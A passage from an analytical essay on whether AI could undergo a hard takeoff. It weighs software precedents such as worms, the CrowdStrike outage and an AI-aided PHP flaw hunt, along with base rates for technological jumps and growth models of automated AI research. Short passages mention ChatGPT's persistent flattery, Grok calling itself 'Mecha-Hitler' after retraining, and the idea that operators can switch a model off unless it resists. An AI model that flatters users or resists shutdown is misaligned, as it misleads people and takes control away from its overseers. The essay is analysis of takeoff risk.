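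The sceptics have a good point. All four loops looked as though they might keep going, but each reached a limit it could not remove. Lenat, who knew EURISKO better than anyone, had hoped for much more from it. The best reply is that all four stopped for much the same reason. People had to supply the new methods or, in EURISKO's case, the knowledge needed to find good ones. AI researchers invent methods, so a system that could do their whole job would remove that limit, though it might then reach another.

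### Programs that spread

Computer worms copy themselves from machine to machine without help and are the usual example of software that gets out of control. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that broke in through faults in common network programs and by guessing passwords. By rough estimates, it reached 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to ignore the answer one time in seven, so copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and had fixes ready within about a day. Many sites had disconnected from the internet to stop the worm, which also stopped them from receiving the fixes by email.

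The Slammer worm of January 2003 was much faster. It was only 376 bytes long and attacked a Microsoft database program. Researchers who reconstructed the outbreak found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. It put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights.

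At its initial rate, Slammer takes about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes, to spread from one machine to 75,000. Another sixteen would have brought the total to almost five billion. But Slammer's own traffic clogged the network, and the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. Operators then blocked the type of message it used. Restarting a computer removed the worm, which existed only in working memory, but an unprotected machine could be infected again.

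The Slammer worm is the best evidence that events in software can move too fast for people to respond. But it is poor evidence about whether software can increase its own capability, because every copy was identical to the first and no better at breaking into computers.

The largest failure by number of machines was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers that used its Falcon program, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the failure interrupted live television in France and Australia and seriously disrupted the container port of Gdansk. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, so machines that came online later were safe. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to delete the file from them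 one at a time. CrowdStrike said that about 97 percent were working again within a week.

These events have affected many more machines over time, from 6,000 in 1988 to 75,000 in 2003 and 8.5 million in 2024. But the 1988 Morris worm hit about a tenth of the internet, while the 2024 CrowdStrike failure hit less than 1 percent of Windows machines. The trend therefore depends on whether size is measured by the number or the share of machines affected, and three events are too few to establish a trend anyway.

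### The websites that went dark in October 2026

In October 2026 news organisations reported that websites around the world had shut down after AI found a flaw in the code behind them. The reports were accurate, but the owners had taken the sites offline as a precaution, rather than an AI or an attacker doing so.

The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that, by a common estimate, runs about 70 percent of websites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about the underlying fault since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. At the foundation's request, Calif, a small security company, began examining the code with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers found that, under the right conditions, an attacker could exploit the fault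 to run programs on a server without a password. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition of companies and PHP's maintainers then worked on the problem for two months. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, independently found the same flaw and a related one.

Details of the flaw leaked on 20 October, and the PHP developers released a fix the next day. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) says that governments and companies took sites offline to protect them from attack while they installed the fix. Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* lists government sites in France, Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands, pages of the Japanese airline ANA and nearly three dozen British government services. Many large platforms stayed online because they used other programming languages or their operators could install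 the fix quickly.

Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the leak, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Nearly a week after the fix came out, only about a quarter of the PHP services that report their version number had it. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that by early November investigators had found 25 compromised firewalls and management servers but no mass break-in. One reason is that the attack depends on how each server is set up, so no single version of the attack works everywhere. Later that month, researchers described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026).

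AI clearly made the research faster. Wiz said that one researcher had done in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. But the fault had survived for so long partly for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes a foundation with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, who were not at first concerned about the fault.

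Finding the flaw did not make the AI any better at finding the next one, so the episode involved no self-amplification. The attack didn't spread by itself either, though Calif had shown earlier in 2026 that a similar one could. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* says the company built a worm for the Chinese messaging service WeChat that would have let a hacker compromise the service rapidly. A worm that used a flaw as common as PHP's could in principle reach far more machines than Slammer did, though having to adapt the attack to each server would slow it down.

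| Case | Jump in capability | Self-amplification | Irreversible worldwide harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting compilers | Small | For one round | No |
| Engelbart's tools | Moderate, over years | Weak, and only through people | No |
| EURISKO | In one game | Until easy variations ran out | No |
| Morris worm | None | More copies, no better | No, fixes within about a day |
| Slammer worm | None | More copies, no better | No, restarting removed it |
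| AlphaZero | Large, in board games | Strong, then levelled off | No |
| CrowdStrike failure | None | None | Worldwide but repairable |
| PHP flaws | Faster security research | None | Worldwide but brief for most sites |

AlphaZero is the only case with both a large jump in capability and strong self-amplification, and it could only play board games. The programs that disrupted the outside world never became more capable. The claim that a hard takeoff has no precedent in software is therefore correct for the event as a whole, but some cases do resemble parts of it.

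### A million programs or ten

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate the chance of an event from past trials. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its estimated chance in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an event that has never happened, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance, *p*, of producing the event, and that at the start all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. The probability of *n* trials in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long clean record makes small values of *p* more plausible than large ones. The estimate is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

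estimate = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] and the second equals 1/(*n* + 1), which gives the result.

To apply the rule, a sceptic has to decide what counts as a trial. The table uses invented round numbers for three possible classes. Its last column gives the estimate for someone who starts out thinking the chance is one in a thousand, as firmly as if they had applied Laplace's rule to 998 clean trials.

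| Class | Trials without a takeoff | Laplace's estimate for the next | Starting from one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,002 | 1 in 1,001,000 |
| AI systems able to do some AI research | 10 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,010 |
| AI systems able to do all of it without people | 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |

The starting assumption barely matters with a million trials, but with ten it determines almost the whole answer, and the two estimates differ by a factor of more than eighty. The last class appears to be empty. In November 2026, METR said after studying Anthropic's internal data that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, Scripps News reported. An estimate of one in two for an empty class reflects only the assumption that all chances are equally plausible.

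The gap widens over several trials. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one takeoff in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). For the next ten systems, that is about one in 100,000 if the record consists of a million programs, and 48 percent if it consists of ten AI systems. The 48 percent is not a credible estimate, because the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is no other information.

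The one-in-a-million figure has a different problem, which is that the rule treats all trials as alike. A payroll program had no way to start a takeoff, so its failure to do so shouldn't count as a trial. Many programs are also close copies of one another, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The ten AI systems also differ, because each generation is more capable than the last. The absence of a takeoff among weaker systems is therefore only a rough guide to what a stronger one might do.

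A sceptic can fairly object that anyone can dismiss precedents by defining the relevant class narrowly enough. An engineer would be foolish to ignore all other bridges just because no two are identical. Someone who wants to exclude most software therefore needs a reason that is independent of the conclusion they hope to reach. In 1965, Good provided one by tying the runaway process to machines that can design better machines, when no such machine existed.

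### An event that leaves nobody to record it

If a program had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record of past software, so people can only observe a history without such an event, however likely it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this kind of bias in 2010 and called it an "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 1,000 planets on which software has a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation in any decade, and another 1,000 on which the chance is 1 percent. After three decades, civilisation survives on about 125 of the dangerous planets and 970 of the safer ones. Historians on all the surviving planets would find no past case of software ending their civilisation. A historian on a dangerous planet who used that record to estimate the risk would greatly underestimate it.

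Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from having survived. Of the 1,095 surviving planets, 89 percent are safer ones, so a historian who reasons like a random survivor should think that theirs is probably one of the safer ones. Others reply that the historian was bound to see a clean record on either kind of planet, so the record isn't evidence for either kind. The dispute matters little for the history of software so far. Even worried people don't think that the spreadsheets and databases of the last eighty years could have killed everyone, so survivorship bias would hide very little. The dispute would matter more if people ran dangerous systems for decades and then treated their own survival as proof of safety.

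The anthropic shadow hides only events that leave no observers. People would have survived to record a program that improved itself rapidly and then ran short of computing power, one that seized half the internet before people disconnected it, or one that became superhuman and was friendly. History contains no such cases. Their absence is real evidence, but most of it again comes from programs that could never have done these things.

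### Trained systems as software

The most obvious reason to treat AI differently from other software is that developers train it, which makes its faults hard to find and correct. Soares gave two examples. Telling ChatGPT to stop flattering its users largely failed, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "Mecha-Hitler" after its developers retrained it to be less "woke".

The difference is real, but Soares overstates it. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's instructions, but within days it withdrew the update and restored the earlier version, as a software company would. Code that people write can also be hard to inspect. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a self-hosting compiler could insert a secret way into other programs and make later versions of itself do the same. Afterwards, the code that people read would contain no trace of the change.

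Even people who worry about AI sometimes classify it as software. Connor Leahy, for example, defines it as "generally software that can do things" in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025). AI also depends on ordinary software. When the internet company Cloudflare failed in November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude went down along with the social network X, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). A model runs on the same kinds of servers as other programs and, unless it resists, its operators can switch it off in the same way.

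Whether software is trained or written by hand also seems to be the wrong distinction for judging whether it could take off. Nobody expects a spam filter to take off, though it is trained, and EURISKO came closer to Good's loop than any spam filter has, though it was written by hand. Being trained may even make one kind of self-amplification harder. EURISKO could read and edit its own heuristics, whereas Soares thinks rapid self-modification is less plausible for current models because they are "giant messes" that they understand no better than people do. They would then have to train successors, which is slower.

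A system is a relevant precedent for a takeoff only if it can do the work that produces better AI. Nearly all software and many trained systems cannot, so the relevant record covers only a few years. Current models are borderline cases because they do part of the research under human direction.

The lack of a precedent is therefore strong evidence that ordinary programs, such as word processors, won't take off. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do research, where the most useful evidence is the history of self-improvement loops that stopped. That history gives sceptics a reason to expect new limits, and it is a reason for caution about predicting endless acceleration just because a loop exists. But it doesn't show where the next limit lies. AlphaZero's loop reached a superhuman level before it levelled off, and a system that stopped improving only after becoming far better than people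 at science would still have completed a hard takeoff.

The same record is a better guide than people worried about a hard takeoff sometimes admit. The worms and the CrowdStrike failure showed how quickly trouble can spread when many machines share the same program, and how awkward repairs become when the network is down. But none of these cases includes a program that noticed people's attempts to stop it and worked out a new way around them. Some malicious programs do block their own removal, but only with tricks that programmers wrote in advance. The failure of EURISKO and similar loops to produce runaway improvement also doesn't answer Soares, who says that self-improvement is "not central at all" to his argument.

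## How often technologies, AI included, have jumped

Technology as a whole offers many more possible precedents than software alone. Between about 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts searched for sudden advances in technologies from pyramids to superconductors to get a baseline for AI.

### Scoring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, compares each advance with the trend before it:

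size of jump in years = (new value − last value) / yearly progress − years since the last value

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. The researchers called a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real surprise.

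Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once does not count as having jumped (AI Impacts, 2019).

The score also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT by weight over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the old trend was exponential, explosives had doubled in power every 500 years, and the bomb added about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress. If the trend was linear, the bomb added about three million years. These are rough calculations from rounded figures, and AI Impacts gives about 7,000 years.

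### Ten large jumps

The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for graphs with abrupt rises. When they described their method, they had not finished examining about fifty of these. They eventually studied 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large jumps were also robust. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can affect several trends.

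| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
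| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of crossing for a weapon | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers regard that figure as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they looked for trends that might contain jumps. Even in this sample, a trend had only about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in an average year. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer guessed that a third of those, or 8 percent of the total, might pass AI Impacts'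 stricter test.

Some famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have caused a jump equal to 10 to 25 years of progress, but the data are poor. The clearest effect of the printing press was faster growth in book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. An invention can evidently be important without causing a jump in the obvious measure.

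### Thresholds and neglected measures

Several of the jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Planes got faster after 1903, but for sixteen years none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed didn't affect the record for crossing it. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first plane, at about 30 miles an hour, would have been only six years ahead of the ocean liners if it could have flown that far. The first plane to cross nonstop, in 1919, flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

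Ballistic missiles are a similar case. They are unpowered for most of their flight, so they must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any plane at the time. Someone who had tracked the increase in rocket speeds could therefore have predicted this jump.

Other jumps occurred in measures that few people were trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air because Germany wanted to frighten Parisians from a great distance, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Across the study, product features such as ship size averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less robust ones, and all other measures averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's argument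 that progress is smoother where many people compete to achieve it.

Nuclear weapons, which Christiano treats as an exception, were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests a reason. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would therefore be very expensive, and its value for money would rise only a little. The same reasoning suggests that AI's economic value should rise more smoothly than its technical ability. That does little to ease worries about a takeover, though, because the power of a technology can matter far more than its price, as it did with the bomb in 1945.

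Jumps and lasting changes in the rate of progress also tend to occur together. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by an average of 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### Abilities that seem to appear at once

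AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest was then just two years old.

The idea that language models gain abilities suddenly comes largely from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

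Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they scored arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, GPT-3's improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. They also made other kinds of neural network seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned scoring as a possible explanation.

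A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Suppose one mistake ruins the whole task, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. Its chance of finishing is then that figure multiplied by itself ten times. In this invented series, each model is 10 percentage points more accurate per step than the one before:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
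| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

The first three improvements add less than 11 percentage points to the share of finished tasks, and the last two add 89. A test of 100 tasks would probably score the first two models at or near zero and hide the progress between them.

The 2023 reply explains why such jumps appear in the scores, but the jumps can still matter. A bank can't use a program that gets nine of the ten steps in a transfer right, so for the bank the program becomes useful quite suddenly. A gentler score, such as accuracy per step, mainly helps with forecasting, because it can show the change coming when a count of finished tasks would give little warning.

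### One benchmark against many

One of the steepest rises of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. The best score at its launch in March was 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7 percent for Astra on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. Astra also scored 99.9 percent that day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness included features OpenAI had designed, so only the 62.7 percent is comparable with the earlier scores.

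Epoch's capability index, by contrast, stayed close to its recent trend over a similar period. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 or 15 points a year. The index covers only public models.

Steady progress on the index and a leap on one benchmark are compatible. When Epoch combines maths benchmarks, it assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

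chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, so even if ability rises steadily, the chance of success stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and then levels off.

Going from 0.50 to 62.7 percent multiplies the odds of success by about 330. On Epoch's trend, ability rises seven or eight points in half a year. If ARC-AGI-3 behaved like a single question, each point would have to slightly more than double the odds, which is very steep: one point would take a model from 50 percent to about 68. Perhaps some of the gain came from a skill that the index barely measures, or from developers working on this kind of puzzle once the benchmark existed.

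AI Impacts' method cannot give this rise a score in years, because a benchmark that starts near zero has no earlier trend. New AI benchmarks often start near zero because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. A sharp rise on one of them is therefore much weaker evidence of a general jump than a similar rise on an old, broad measure.

### Faster since the reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's early data and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly those from the following six months.

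| Measure | What it tracks | Did progress accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's capability index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | How long a task takes skilled people if a model completes it half the time | Yes |
| Combined maths index | Problems from school contests to research level | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Writing code for unusual machine-learning tasks | No |

Two straight lines best fit the three measures that accelerated, one for older models and one for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's "thinking" models. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a new rate of progress in older technologies.

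Epoch could not isolate the cause because several changes came within a few months. Developers gave models more computing power for answering questions and trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch also warns that the three measures consist largely of maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change might not show up.

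Several other accelerating curves fitted the three measures almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. One of the eight candidates was a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Grace's study includes an example of how such curves can mislead. The size of British warships grew along a curve close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of about 400. But ships did not keep growing along the curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one larger than the *Great Eastern*.

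### Mathematics as a preview

Mathematics is the best recent example of an ability that rose abruptly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks AI's ability to do AI research will rise the same way. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

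AI has made rapid progress in mathematics. In his talk *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026), a mathematician who works on computer proofs, recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on the subject. He says it then "suddenly became very good at proving theorems". Within the year, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Transformation*, a column for *Quanta Magazine*, Kakaes notes that mathematicians directed the agents, that the work built on a long research programme, and that people disputed who deserved the credit.

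Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he believed he had found a proof, with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon got the proof to run in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, but that mathematicians were only starting to understand it.

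Patel's timeline makes the rise in AI's mathematical ability look a little more sudden than it was. He says that in 2024 a model could barely solve any problems in a school maths competition. But Avigad notes that two specialised systems from Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. General models then reached gold in 2025 and began solving open problems in 2026, so progress was very fast but had intermediate stages.

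Patel's case for AI research has three main parts. The first is that developers can measure success by testing how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The second is that much of AI research consists of combining known ideas and trying them persistently, which current models do well. He says, for instance, that researchers had what they needed to invent the Transformer two years before they did. The third, added in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), is that improvements in learning methods carry over to other work. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for generating images.

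The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI systems can prove theorems but have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. This is a good answer for the research companies do now, but it would be less convincing if further progress required an idea as new as the first neural network was.

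Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't cheat. Patel answers that predicting unseen text is already such a measure. But models that predict text well still need much more training to become useful, and developers have trouble saying exactly what they want from that training. Patel also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better training data contributed more than better designs to progress in prediction among models from 2019 to 2026. Most of the data improvement came from filtering and generating text, which he considers ordinary work for AI researchers.

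Epoch's April results are some evidence against Patel's view. Only one of its four measures, WeirdML, did not accelerate, and it is the closest of the four to AI research because it tests how well models write programs that learn from data. The result can't refute Patel, since it predates his essay by several months and comes from a short record. But if AI research were about to follow mathematics, one would expect progress on small machine-learning tasks to speed up first.

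Hanson doubts that such gains would spread even if they continued. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares AI to a country that trains its people mainly in maths. The best of them might do well in other jobs, but the country would not get rich by selling maths advice. He sees little sign that progress in maths and coding has made AI much better at most other work. A conversation Patel recalls in *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the maths educator, partly supports this. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected gold to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

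Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a famous maths problem but can't edit his videos. His argument requires AI to become exceptional at AI research and then use that ability to find better general methods, so success in mathematics doesn't have to carry over to other fields by itself. That success makes the first step more plausible, but it isn't an example of the second, because a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't make the next model smarter.

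### A jump in general ability

Broad measures of AI show no sudden leap to a much higher level of general ability. They show a lasting acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, with a smaller one-off gain at the start. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's assumption that general capability won't leap far ahead of the resources going into it. However, the public record covers only a few years and includes no model that could do AI research alone.

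AI Impacts' low base rate for hundred-year jumps is poor evidence against the kind of jump that would matter in AI. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so when a field is already moving this fast, a step can be enormous in practice and still look minor. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch's index in March 2023, and Astra scored 41 points higher three and a half years later. If a company released a model tomorrow that was 41 points ahead of Astra, the jump would equal less than three years of progress at 15 points a year, too small for AI Impacts to count even as moderate.

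The history of flight suggests one way such a jump could happen. According to Patel's essay, as quoted by Noah Smith on Noahpinion, AI already works at about ten times human speed. That speed is of limited use while people have to find and correct its mistakes. If AI became reliable enough to finish research projects alone, its full speed advantage could become useful all at once, as the speed of planes did for transatlantic travel when they could make the crossing.

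One weakness of this comparison is that researchers can give AI half of a project and do the rest themselves, while a plane that could fly only halfway across the ocean was useless for the crossing. AI Impacts similarly notes that drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. Most of the benefit of faster research might therefore arrive gradually, unless checking the AI's work remains the main source of delay until the end.

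## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

If AI automates AI research, progress could speed up once and then hold at the new pace, or each improvement could arrive sooner than the last. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Yudkowsky argued in general terms that progress would keep accelerating. A simple model adapted from growth economics shows what that would require.

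### The basic model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed stock of chips can do. Let *E* be the total research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Both start at 1. The model assumes that

A = E^r

where *r* is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, effort has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

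Now suppose that AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort builds up at a rate proportional to *A*. In suitable units of time,

dE/dt = A = E^r

Every doubling of *A* multiplies *E* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce doing that work is twice as large. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

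length of a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the previous doubling

The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4th | 48 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| 10th | 256 years | 6 months | 8 days |
| All ten | 511 years | 5 years | 20 months |

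Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1, speeds up if it is above 1, and is exponential at exactly 1. Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. Even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41 percent more work than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce grows by more than that.

If *r* stayed at 2 forever, the doubling times would add up to about 20.5 months, at which point the equation would give infinite efficiency. This is not a forecast, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes would outweigh the Earth within about two days if they never ran short of food, yet the equation for their growth correctly describes their first few hours in a dish. In the same way, the model could correctly describe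 a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency and fail soon afterwards.

There must be a limit to what software can do with a given set of chips, and *r* has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, three numbers determine the outcome: the distance to that limit, *r*, and the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research.

### Estimates of r

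Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human effort has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For algorithms in general, they found a median improvement of 28 percent a year on problems with large amounts of data. Employment in programming and degrees in computer science had grown by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

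Most of their other figures come from Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as a measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The estimate for image recognition has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even this field could fall on either side of the threshold. The true uncertainty is wider, because a count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are. The estimate also measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the basic model depends on the computing power needed to run one.

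Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double *r*, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, might double it again. These adjustments gave a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But the past gains came while computing power was growing rapidly, and a loop that runs on software alone would have to continue without additional chips. For that case they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

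Those values are in the outer columns of the doubling table, where a thousandfold gain takes five centuries at one end of the range and 20 months at the other. The adjustments also rest mostly on judgement, and any one of them could move *r* across the threshold. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way, which seems about as much as the data can support.

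Their estimate of the initial speed-up is separate from *r*. They judged that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and just under four for the cost of running them. They estimated that a leading developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of its model, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guessed that so many extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

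The first AI able to do all the research might be much less productive than that. It might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the computation needed to fall soon afterwards, but in this case the initial speed-up would be gradual.

### Why the length of each round matters

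Ord uses an equation of the form dA/dt = kA^p. He calls the exponent *r*, but it differs from the *r* in the basic model. Substituting A = E^r into the basic model gives p = 2 − 1/r, so p and r pass 1 at the same point.

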